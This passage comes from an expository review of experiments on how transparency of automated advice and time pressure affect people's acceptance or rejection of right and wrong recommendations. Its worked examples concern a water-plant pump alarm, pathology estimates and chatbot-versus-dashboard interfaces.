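| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in rejecting wrong advice. With high transparency, people made about four more correct decisions per 100 missions, almost entirely because they accepted correct advice more often. They still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations.

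During practice without the aid, the same people chose correctly about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the aid and low transparency, they chose correctly in roughly 82% of missions, so the recommendation alone seems to have saved time without improving accuracy. With high transparency, they chose correctly in about 86%. The comparisons with practice are rough because people had only 20 practice missions and were still learning.

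The time saving of about 8% is calculated from correct decisions only. This can produce a false saving, but it is unlikely to have done so here. People got more missions right with high transparency, and if the additional missions were harder than average, they would have raised the average time.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reasons help more when the aid is often wrong. The study divided 193 people, mostly students, into four groups, each using an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable and a display with either medium or high transparency. The medium-transparency display showed the aid's final score for each vehicle, and the high-transparency display also showed the conditions the aid had counted and their effect. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether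 the aid's information was accurate. A hit required both answers to be right, so the hit rates aren't comparable with the acceptance rates above.

High transparency raised hits from 88% to 94%. With the medium-transparency display, people had fewer hits when the aid was unreliable, but with the high-transparency display, the aid's reliability made no significant difference to hits. Seeing the full calculation apparently helped people use good advice from an aid they had learned to doubt.

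The high display didn't protect people from the opposite problem, accepting wrong advice. Among those using the more reliable aid, people with the high display rejected 65% of wrong advice and people with the medium display rejected 67%, so the additional information made almost no difference. People with the high display and the less reliable aid rejected 76%. The difference between 76% and 65% is tentative, because the overall test for such a pattern was not significant and nobody using the more reliable aid saw more than 12 wrong recommendations.

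Gegoff and colleagues found a much larger time saving, with the time per correct decision falling from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. The additional question may explain part of this, since a display of what the aid counted is a direct help in judging whether its information is accurate. Trust depended on the aid's reliability (2.30 against 3.14 out of 5), but transparency had no significant effect on it.

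*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the Western Australian group's experiments. On average, higher transparency led people to accept correct advice more often, decide faster, report less workload and trust the aid more. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice. This is good evidence about one task, but the experiments used the same laboratory, display design and student population.

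Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in another experiment on managing several vehicles (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), more transparency increased people's bias towards agreeing with the advice, reduced their rejection of wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity (their ability to tell right advice from wrong). The pooled analysis evidently leaves this experiment out, since sensitivity improved in all four of the earlier experiments it covers.

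### Attempts to make people check more

If people with a transparent display still miss a quarter of the aid's errors, they may need a prompt to use the display. The Western Australian researchers have tried several such prompts.

In the 2024 experiment, about half the participants also saw the aid's confidence level, and knew that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The lower label was a useful warning, because it appeared on 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations in each block. Participants rejected 74% of wrong advice with the lower label, compared with 64% with the higher one. But they also accepted less of the right advice (87% against 91%) and took longer. The lower label made them more cautious without making them better at finding errors, and overall they did no better than people who saw no labels. High transparency didn't change this.

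The 2025 experiments let people choose the aid's level of transparency, on the theory that they would study information more carefully if they had asked for it. The aid was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 73 students selected high transparency for 39% of missions, and about one in six never selected it. In the second, 88 students selected it for 43% of missions, and nearly one in four never did. Yet selecting it had no drawback, because the information appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen.

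Tatasciore and colleagues found that students chose high transparency more often for missions they expected to be difficult. In the first experiment, the missions for which they chose it had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. But being able to choose did not make students more accurate than having either level fixed. The results don't show whether they chose high transparency too rarely or didn't benefit from it, because the missions for which they chose it were also harder.

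Raising the stakes didn't help either. Participants lost more of their bonus for errors on missions marked high-risk, but they asked for high transparency about as often as on low-risk missions (40% versus 37%) and were no more accurate. In an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of penalty, participants checked more and rejected wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher, so the effect of stakes remains unsettled.

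*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct prompt, a message that appeared when people's trust was inappropriate and told them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of higher transparency, which again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

Practice may matter more than prompts. In the second 2025 experiment, high transparency led to faster decisions and better sensitivity among students who used a fixed display in the last 50 missions, but students who used it in the first 50 did equally well with low and high transparency. A technician who first sees such a display during a real alarm may therefore benefit little from it.

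### A reason with nothing to check it against

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, used a task in which evidence builds up over time. Each of 126 people recruited online steered a ship around a screen with six other ships and had to work out which of the six was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted them by moving closer or shadowed them by copying their moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random. People could make between 5 and 35 moves before answering, so the number of moves measures how much evidence they wanted.

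From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship. Half the participants also saw a reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. The aid was right 87% of the time, and people using it answered correctly 75% of the time, far more often than without it.

| | Highlight only | Highlight and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Average number of moves | 15.1 | 16.5 |
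| Wrong advice followed | 68% | 74% |

Giving the reason made a significant difference to trust but not to the other measures, including overall accuracy. Patton and colleagues found that people did notice the reason, because they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before.

The researchers suggest that participants either were too busy remembering earlier moves to use the reason, or already recognised a ship's behaviour once the aid had pointed it out. When participants chose the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the reason.

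The form of the reason may also have contributed. People had to remember their last 15 moves to check that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13, whereas students in the vehicle task could look at the map. The reason also omitted the counts for the other five ships. If ship 5 had matched on 12 of the 15 moves, the case against ship 2 would have been weak, but the message would not have shown this. A claim that one option is the most suspicious needs evidence about the alternatives, as Fok and Weld argued about the nearest exit from a maze. A replay of recent moves, with the counts for all six ships, would have been a better test of whether evidence helps.

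### Other tasks and trained operators

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, just over half of them military. Twelve tested people without expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because many studies reported too few statistics. They grouped the experiments by what people had to do.

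| Participants' role | Experiments | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Better decisions and no added workload; mixed results on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Moderately better awareness and performance, with one clear exception |
| Only monitor | 6 | No clear pattern |

Accepting or rejecting an alert is in the first row, where the results are most encouraging. But even there, one study found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. According to the review, people in three experiments got better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. However, its detailed account mentions rejections in only one of these experiments and reports better decision accuracy in the other two. When most proposals are right, people can become more accurate overall just by agreeing more often.

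Patton and colleagues, who include Wickens, cite a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) and two narrative reviews as evidence that showing a system's reasoning usually improves the joint performance of person and automation, especially when people respond to recommendations. They also cite the meta-analysis as evidence that transparency helps people match their trust to a system's reliability. Their own experiment is an exception on both points, because trust rose but people did not use the advice any better.

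The clear exception in the second row comes from three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), who tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. As van de Merwe and colleagues describe them, the first two experiments examined automation of individual components. The more transparent version, among other things, showed automatic activity beside the components on the operators' ordinary displays. With this version, operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations in the process and found the work less complex.

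In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while the operators supervised. Separate displays showed the agent's current step, its past and planned actions and any alerts. These didn't improve the operators' awareness or workload, or help them achieve their goals. Operators with the displays also detected fewer deviations and verified less information than those who had only the ordinary plant readings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators couldn't follow the process and the agent at the same time. The automation also differed between the experiments, so the display's location may not fully explain the result. For the pump alert, the result is still a reason to mark the relevant stretch on the technician's existing curves before adding another screen.

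Van de Merwe and others (2024) tested 34 ship navigators in a later experiment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft list it among the studies of experts that generally support transparency, but also cite it as a reason for caution when decisions are urgent.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 US Army technical report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, appears to be the strongest evidence against transparency, but its results are inconsistent. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a target centred and managing fuel. An automated system estimated their workload and either took over tasks or suggested that the aviators hand them over. The transparent version had a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the system would act. The opaque version showed only the switches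 that turned automation on and off.

The report's summary concludes that transparency raised workload and made pilots worse at projecting what would happen next, and it recommends opaque displays by default. But most of the averages in the report's table are in the opposite direction. The figures below combine its voluntary and automatic handovers.

| | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
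| Warning-light score (0 to 100) | 65 | 67 |
| Questions about what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Questions about the current situation's meaning (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Workload questionnaire (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

The first four differences are significant, but only the fourth supports the summary. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. Once the signs are restored, the scores show that pilots multitasked better with the transparent panel, so either the table is mislabeled or the conclusion is backwards. Pilots' own ratings of workload and trust did not differ significantly. The study also didn't measure whether pilots caught wrong advice, so it can't show whether giving reasons helps them do so.

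### Why agreement rises more reliably than error detection

In the 2024 experiment, when transparency was low, students rejected only 72% of the wrong advice but accepted 86% of the right advice, so they had more room to improve at catching errors. This contradicts the simplest explanation, that they already rejected nearly all the wrong advice and couldn't improve.

Chance could also explain the result, because each person saw only a third as many wrong recommendations as right ones. If people's rejection rates with the two displays correlated at about 0.5, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 3.5 percentage points. The true improvement could then be as large as 4 or 5 points, close to the gain in accepting right advice. The pooled analysis of six experiments makes chance a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't rule out a small improvement.

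The display probably helps more when the advice is right, because a student who mistakenly thinks that Plan B is faster can see from the chart where their calculation went wrong. When the advice is wrong, the chart contains the clue to the error, but it also presents the wrong vehicle as "better" and outlines it in green. Some people may notice the missing storm while others find the neat calculation convincing, so an unchanged rejection rate could hide two effects that cancel out. The experiments recorded only people's choices, so they can't separate these effects, and the researchers recommend tracking eye movements or making people uncover each piece of information.

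People also have less reason to check an aid that is usually right, which is how Gegoff and colleagues explain their results. A clearer display makes it easier to compare the chart and map, but it also makes people feel safer accepting the advice without comparing them.

Agreeing more readily can be reasonable. In the 2024 experiment, high transparency improved sensitivity, which people could have used to reject more wrong advice. By the signal detection model's estimate, if their bias had stayed at −0.25 instead of moving to −0.39, they would have caught about one more error per 100 missions but rejected about 1.6 more right recommendations. Agreeing more was therefore the better policy if both mistakes were equally harmful. It was worse if accepting wrong advice did more than about 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, which may well be true of a decision that could cut off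 a town's water.

For such decisions, a display could make errors easier to see. In the vehicle task, people had to notice that a symbol was missing. The chart could instead list all the conditions on each path and mark any that the aid had left out, if separate software compiled the list. None of these experiments tested this.

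## How time pressure changes the use of evidence

Students in the vehicle experiments usually had up to 25 or 30 seconds for each mission, long enough to compare the Recommender's chart with the map. Many operators have less time. One argument for attaching evidence is that it protects decision quality when time is short, because operators can confirm at a glance what they would otherwise have to search for. This assumes that operators have time to read the evidence, choose to read it, and can judge it quickly. How researchers put people under pressure determines which of these assumptions an experiment tests.

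### Kinds of time pressure

| Kind of pressure | What happens to a slow operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deadline | The chance to decide disappears | A controller will stop a pump in 12 seconds |
| Cost per second | The loss keeps growing | Water is escaping from a burst main |
| High rate of cases | Other cases wait | Forty alerts arrive in an hour |
| Felt urgency | Nothing | A timer on the screen turns red |

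Only a hard deadline can make it impossible for the operator to read the evidence. Other kinds of time pressure make reading it less attractive.

The length of a time limit is hard to interpret unless we know how long the task takes. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) to show that a time limit doesn't necessarily create pressure, and describes models that compare the time available with the time required. Researchers also label limits inconsistently. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) counts 15 seconds as low pressure and 4 seconds as high, while an experiment with the vehicle task counts 12 seconds as high.

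Researchers seldom penalize people for each second they take, but in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) penalized them for checking an aid's advice. Participants assigned vehicles to missions with the aid's help, and could accept the penalty to verify its advice with a calculator. They verified more often when the decision was risky. People with the more transparent aid verified less often than those with the less transparent one, and their decisions were no more accurate. They seem to have relied on the reasons on the screen instead of checking independently. A time penalty might have the same effect, but unlike the penalty in this study, it would also leave less time for the decision itself.

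### A 12-second decision

Suppose a pressure alarm sounds at the water plant, and a controller will stop pump 3 in 12 seconds unless the technician cancels the shutdown. An AI alert reads, "False alarm, faulty pressure sensor. Cancel the shutdown." It links to a passage in the maintenance log. The technician needs 7 seconds to assess the situation from the flow and pressure curves and 8 seconds to read the passage, so there isn't time to do both in full.

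| What the technician does | Time | What the technician gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses fully, reads the whole passage | 15 seconds | The decision, which comes too late |
| Assesses fully, skips the passage | 7 seconds | Any check of the evidence |
| Assesses fully, reads for 5 seconds | 12 seconds | The last three-eighths of the passage |
| Reads the whole passage, assesses for 4 seconds | 12 seconds | Nearly half of the assessment |
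| Assesses fully, reads a one-line record | 10 seconds | The background in the passage |

A technician who stops reading partway through a passage may miss an important fact at the end. For example, a log might first record that a sensor read too high on Tuesday, then that it was replaced on Wednesday. A technician who stopped at Tuesday would wrongly feel sure that the sensor still read too high.

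The one-line record in the last row is a highlighted pair of readings, "Sensor A 9.8 bar, sensor B 5.1 bar", which takes 3 seconds to read. It shows that two sensors on the same pipe disagree, but the technician still needs the flow curve to work out which one is wrong. The record is therefore useful only because it leaves time for the full assessment.

Suppose technicians would catch 80% of wrong alerts by reading the passage and 60% by reading the line. The passage is the better attachment when they have 25 seconds, but a technician who has 12 seconds and assesses the situation first can't finish it, so the line is better. A plant that tested both formats without a deadline would therefore choose the passage, which is the wrong format for this alarm.

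These times are averages, and a designer also has to allow for slower decisions. If the totals vary with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, about 16% of decisions with the one-line record would take longer than 12 seconds, compared with about 93% with the full passage. The short format also makes the technician more dependent on the software that selects the line. If it selects a misleading reading, the technician has no time to look for another.

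### Half the time with the same display

Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested the effect of time pressure most directly, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* Their participants did the vehicle task, deciding after either 25 or 12 seconds. With the shorter time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. With higher transparency, they used it more accurately, trusted the aid more and found it more usable. But high transparency did not reduce the harm caused by the shorter time.

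An invented example shows how these results are compatible. Suppose people using a low-transparency display decide correctly in 84% of missions at 25 seconds and 76% at 12 seconds, while people using a high-transparency display reach 88% and 80%. The high-transparency display raises accuracy by four percentage points at either time limit, and the shorter limit lowers it by eight points with either display. A plant that already has a 12-second limit should install the high-transparency display, but a plant that cuts its operators' time from 25 to 12 seconds and adds the display to compensate would still drop from 84% to 80%.

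In the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, students who had up to 25 seconds took an average of 11 to 12 seconds to make correct decisions, so the 12-second limit was probably long enough for many missions. It would mainly have affected the slower missions, which were probably the ones where students most needed to compare the chart with the map.

Tatasciore and colleagues also cite evidence that transparency doesn't make up for the drawbacks of doing other tasks at the same time. A technician with three alarms sounding faces both time pressure and competing tasks.

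### Timers without a deadline

People can neglect evidence even when they have time to read it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI system recommended a medicine and gave a short reason, which people could check against the rules. It recommended the best medicine (1 point) 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one (0.5 points) 20% of the time and a wrong one (0 points) 20% of the time, so the AI alone would average 0.70 points.

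In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw two timers, one for the full 20 minutes and one for a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned orange and then red but never cut anyone off. The rest had the same 20 minutes without timers, so the groups differed in how rushed people felt. In the table, overreliance is how often people gave the AI's answer when it recommended an inferior or wrong medicine.

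| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Time, no timers | Time, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 seconds | 44 seconds | – | – |
| AI advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 seconds | 41 seconds | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 seconds | 55 seconds | 36% | 44% |

Timers lowered scores by 0.15 points among people without AI, but by only 0.03 among people with AI. Copying could explain the smaller drop, because anyone who always followed the AI's advice would have scored 0.70 at any speed. Every group with AI advice also saw the reason for it, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the reason had any effect.

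People in a hurry seem to have made less use of the reason. When the advice came first, timers significantly raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. Yet these people took 41 seconds on average, out of a recommended 60, so many of them had time to check the reason and didn't. Checking it also had a limited effect in this task, because an inferior medicine treated some of the symptoms and would pass the check. People could find the better medicine only by comparing the alternatives.

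Whether it is better to show the advice before or after a person answers depends on how many cases are waiting. At the average speeds with timers, a person who sees the advice first finishes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes, scoring 21.7 points and missing 7.6. A person who answers first finishes about 22, scoring 16.6 points and missing 5.2. For a long queue, showing the advice first is better unless a missed point does more than about twice as much harm as a scored point does good. If only a few cases arrive, showing the advice first loses this advantage, and the lower overreliance from answering first matters more.

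Whether it is better to see the AI's advice before or after giving a first answer may also depend on the person. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, the half of participants who overrelied most on the AI scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. The researchers explored this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

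### What a hurried person falls back on

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a course from ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences. They saw the AI's prediction alongside the facts before giving their own answer, and each case lasted 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, then reversed its prediction in eight cases where participants had learned enough to recognize the error.

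People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time didn't make them reject advice indiscriminately. But the AI's overall accuracy implies that it was also wrong in seven of those 28 cases, and people mostly missed those errors. More time helped when they knew enough to use it. They also gave up nothing by taking the extra time, because nobody could move on before it ran out.

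The researchers attribute the result to anchoring, which means adjusting too little from the first answer one sees. They model it by multiplying the odds from a person's own information by the odds from the AI's advice, with the advice odds raised to a power β. A β of 1 gives the advice its proper weight, and a higher β represents anchoring.

Suppose the technician's curves make cavitation eight times as likely as a worn bearing, but an alert that is right 85% of the time indicates a worn bearing. The alert's odds for a worn bearing are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. With β = 1, the combined odds of a worn bearing are 5.7/8, or about 0.7 to 1, so the technician should still suspect cavitation. With β = 1.5, the technician treats the alert's odds as 13.5 to 1, which raises the combined odds to about 1.7 to 1, and follows the wrong alert.

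In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then made a final decision. The researchers varied the time for each phase. With more time for the final decision, people were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of extra time for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers.

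More time therefore moved people away from the AI's answer in one experiment and towards it in the other. Hurried people may stay with the answer they had first, whether it was the AI's or their own, which would explain both results. The tasks were different, though, and following more suggestions is an improvement only if the suggestions are right. Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders in one task and found that timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when the advice came first and by 8 when people answered first. The larger increase with advice first fits this explanation, but the published standard errors suggest that the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

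Asking for an answer first also leaves less time to read the evidence. In the 12-second example, the technician would form a judgement in 7 seconds and have 5 left for the alert and its evidence. The technician could probably read the one-line record in that time, but not the passage.

### How much of the evidence people look at

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much of an image people leave unexamined when they hurry. In the experiment, 45 novices looked for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags, with a limit of either 10 or 5 seconds. They saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second, then only the part inside a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers knew how much of the bag they had examined. In half the trials, an automated aid indicated whether the bag contained a threat, but not where.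 It was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

Accuracy fell from 90.4% with a 10-second limit to 83.7% with a 5-second limit, and people's sensitivity to threats fell from 2.81 to 1.96. The shorter limit increased missed threats by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by 4.0, though part of the rise in misses may come from the scoring, which counted failing to answer in time as "no threat". In bags without a threat, people with 5 seconds examined a smaller area before giving up. People with the aid also stopped sooner on these bags than people without it.

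The threat's location also mattered more when time was short. The researchers put 70% of the threats in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the threat was in that quarter, but with 10 seconds the location made no difference. If operators behave similarly, those in a hurry will look where they have found useful information before, and an alert would work better if it always showed the decisive reading in the same place.

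The aid did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit, and it lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%, partly because people working alone were already more accurate than the aid. With 5 seconds, however, people's sensitivity was below the aid's 2.59, so they might have gained by following it more closely. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that they did. They contrast this with earlier experiments by Rice and others, in which people under much stronger time pressure relied more on a highly reliable aid and lost less accuracy.

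The luggage aid gave a verdict without evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what attached evidence would have done. An outline around the suspicious object would have been a better test, because it would have shown people where to look and let them check the claim at the same time.

### Pathologists under a time limit

Experiments with trained operators are rarer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with estimates from a working AI model. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

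The researchers measured reliance by how far the experts moved from their first estimate towards the AI's:

reliance = distance moved / (distance moved + distance still separating the final estimate from the AI's).

A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. For example, if an expert first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, a score of 0.4 would mean a final estimate of 28%, and 0.6 would mean 32%. The experts relied on the AI significantly more when they had a time limit.

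Even a small shift in an estimate can matter near a threshold. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one type of DNA test requires. In about 7% of the estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side. The time limit didn't make this more common, but with 28 experts and 20 images, 7% is only about 39 cases, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. The time limit did make the resulting errors larger. In the example, if the true figure was 20%, both final estimates would be wrong, and the one that relied more on the AI would be further off.

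AI help nevertheless made the experts more accurate overall, and the time limit hurt their accuracy less than when they worked alone. Some of this gain may come from practice, since everyone did the unaided round first. The results support giving hurried experts good advice, but the experiment didn't compare AI estimates with and without supporting evidence, so it doesn't show that evidence protects them from bad advice.

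More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But experience may not remove the problem. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a trauma-care experiment, starts from the premise that emergency clinicians can be subject to cognitive biases despite their training in urgent decisions.

### Checking before or after the urgent moment

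If a technician can't read the evidence in 12 seconds, the plant can move some of the checking to a quieter time. None of these experiments tested this directly, but their results are relevant to how well it might work.

Before an emergency, an engineer can find out which kinds of alert are usually right, and the plant can decide which ones technicians should act on immediately. Rastogi and colleagues proposed a related approach, which gives people the maximum time when the AI's confidence is low and the minimum when it is high. If the AI has low confidence in a third of cases and those get 25 seconds while the rest get 10, the average is 15 seconds. In their second experiment, people working this way rejected more of the AI's wrong low-confidence predictions when they also saw its confidence, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

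With that approach, operators spend the least time checking errors the AI makes with high confidence. Checking in advance has a similar limit, because it shows how often a type of alert is right but not whether a particular alert is. It can also go out of date. For example, an audit of a pressure sensor on Tuesday would no longer apply if someone replaced the sensor on Wednesday.

Checking afterwards works when the operator can reverse the decision. The technician could cancel the shutdown within 12 seconds, read the full passage during the next minute, and stop the pump manually if the alert was wrong. The rule for when a check is worth its cost then needs another factor, r, the share of the loss that the operator can still prevent:

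p × q × L × r > cost of checking.

A late check that takes 40 seconds is worthwhile if it can still prevent at least 28% of a 1,800-second loss, given a 10% error rate and an 80% chance of finding an error. It may prevent that much if a pump is running under the wrong settings, but not if a pipe has already burst.

Operators may also hurry the later check or defend the choice they have made. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. After their first timed period, they kept working quickly even without the timers. Cao and colleagues found that people tend to keep their first answers, so the technician who cancelled the shutdown may defend that decision when reviewing the evidence. A colleague who wasn't involved might read the log more critically, but if only one technician works the night shift, that colleague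 may not arrive until morning.

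## AI outputs compared with dashboards

Until that colleague arrives, the technician can still use the dashboard, which shows pressure, flow and vibration for every pump, including those without alerts. An AI answer about pump 3 won't show that pump 5 has also started to vibrate unless somebody asks about pump 5 or the system raises a second alert.

Monitoring a plant by asking a chatbot questions would be slow. Suppose the plant has six pumps with five measures each, and the chatbot takes 20 seconds to report one measure. A technician would need ten minutes to check all 30, and the first answer would be almost ten minutes old by the end. The technician could instead ask whether anything looks unusual, but the answer would depend on the AI system's criteria for "unusual" and would leave out any problem they don't cover.

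A chart also shows how a reading has changed. An alert that gives only the current bearing temperature, 71 °C, does not show whether it has climbed steadily since midnight, jumped in the last minute or already started to fall. The AI could describe the trend, but the technician would then depend on its wording and its choice of starting time.

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people, mostly computer science students, who had used both a chatbot and a dashboard to solve problems in a simulated factory. One said the dashboard was useful before they knew what to ask, and the chatbot was useful once they had a specific question. Others found the dashboard confusing or overwhelming, and one zoomed in on a machine and couldn't find the way back. People see a problem on a dashboard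 only if they are looking at it, whereas an alert can reach a technician working in another building.

### Which format suits which question

Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit predicts that people solve problems better when the way information is presented matches the kind of thinking the task needs. Vessey originally applied it to tables and graphs. Tables suit tasks that depend on exact values, such as reading the pressure at 02:00, and graphs suit tasks that depend on relationships, such as judging whether two curves rise together. When the format doesn't match the task, people have to convert the information in their heads, for example by imagining the curve from a table of 60 vibration readings. This takes effort and can cause mistakes.

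A chatbot answers in sentences, one after another, while a dashboard shows many things at once. Extending the theory to these formats gives predictions like these for the water plant:

| The technician's question | What it requires | Format the theory favours |
|---|---|---|
| What was the suction pressure at 02:00? | One exact value | AI answer or table |
| What vibration limit does the manual give? | One fact from a document | AI answer |
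| Is the vibration on pump 3 levelling off? | The shape of a curve | Chart |
| Which of the six pumps is behaving differently? | A comparison of many curves | Dashboard |

Figliè and colleagues cite an experiment by Speier and Morris (2003) that compared text-based and visual interfaces for querying data. People were more accurate with the text interface on simple tasks and with the visual interface on complex ones. The experiment predates language models, which can find and combine the values themselves, so the same pattern might not apply to them.

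### Chatbots and dashboards with the same data

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries between December 2025 and February 2026. Each manager used either a dashboard or a chatbot to complete three tasks with a year of simulated factory data. The chatbot drew on the same data as the dashboard and ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model much weaker than current ones. The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the other two required finding and combining more values.

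| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Time, task 1 | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Time, task 2 | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Time, task 3 | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |
| Accuracy score, task 1 | 93% | 86% |
| Accuracy score, task 2 | 87% | 83% |
| Accuracy score, task 3 | 47% | 50% |

Chatbot users were clearly faster on the first task. Dashboard users were faster on the other two, but those differences could be due to chance. Over all three tasks, neither time nor accuracy differed significantly. Chatbot users were also more accurate on the first task, but this result is uncertain because a supplementary analysis found no significant difference in accuracy on any single task. Scores on the harder tasks measure agreement with the researchers' scoring rules, and Figliè and colleagues accept that other answers may have been reasonable.

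Managers reported a lower workload with the chatbot. The difference shrank as the tasks became harder but didn't disappear, so they found the chatbot easier even on tasks where it gave them no measurable advantage.

The chatbot's lead shrank, as the researchers had predicted, but the results don't fit the simple version of cognitive fit theory. Finding the lowest day means comparing values, which a chart should make easy, yet the chatbot was faster. The chatbot lost its lead on the later tasks, which were mainly analytical, the kind the theory associates with tables and text. Figliè and colleagues suggest that learning to use the dashboard took more time on the first task than its charts saved. They also cite later versions of the theory, in which people rely more on visual formats as analysis becomes more complex.

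Practice could explain the pattern too. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users had more experience by the time they reached the harder third task. If experience is why they caught up, an operator who had used the same dashboard for years might do better than a chatbot user even on simple questions.

The experiment may also have made the chatbot look faster than it would be at work. Of the 64 chatbot users, 29 pasted at least part of the written instructions into the chat, which a technician facing an unexplained vibration could not do. Those 29 finished about 59 seconds sooner on average than the other chatbot users, though they may have been faster workers anyway.

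Results from the earlier study suggest that complexity is only part of the explanation. Its two harder tasks had the same complexity score, based on how many pieces of information people had to find and combine. In one, people chose the cutting machine that would save the most energy by switching off automatically when idle. Chatbot users took 46% less time and gave better answers. In the other, people chose a sequence of machines for an urgent order. Chatbot users took 30% longer, but this could be due to chance because each group had only about ten people. The chatbot may do best when one clear question covers the whole task. Several interviewees valued being able to ask a single question like this, and some said the chatbot's usefulness depended on phrasing the question well.

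The same people's preferences depended on whether they needed speed or confidence. When speed mattered, 15 said they would choose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot alone. One said that seeing the raw data gave them more confidence. Some had asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer changed.

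The managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's. They were more willing to act on the chatbot's information after checking it with another analytical tool. The chatbot did not directly show the basis of its answers, so the experiment did not test answers with attached evidence. Showing the relevant records beside each answer might have let managers check it without opening another tool.

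#### Different formats, different mistakes

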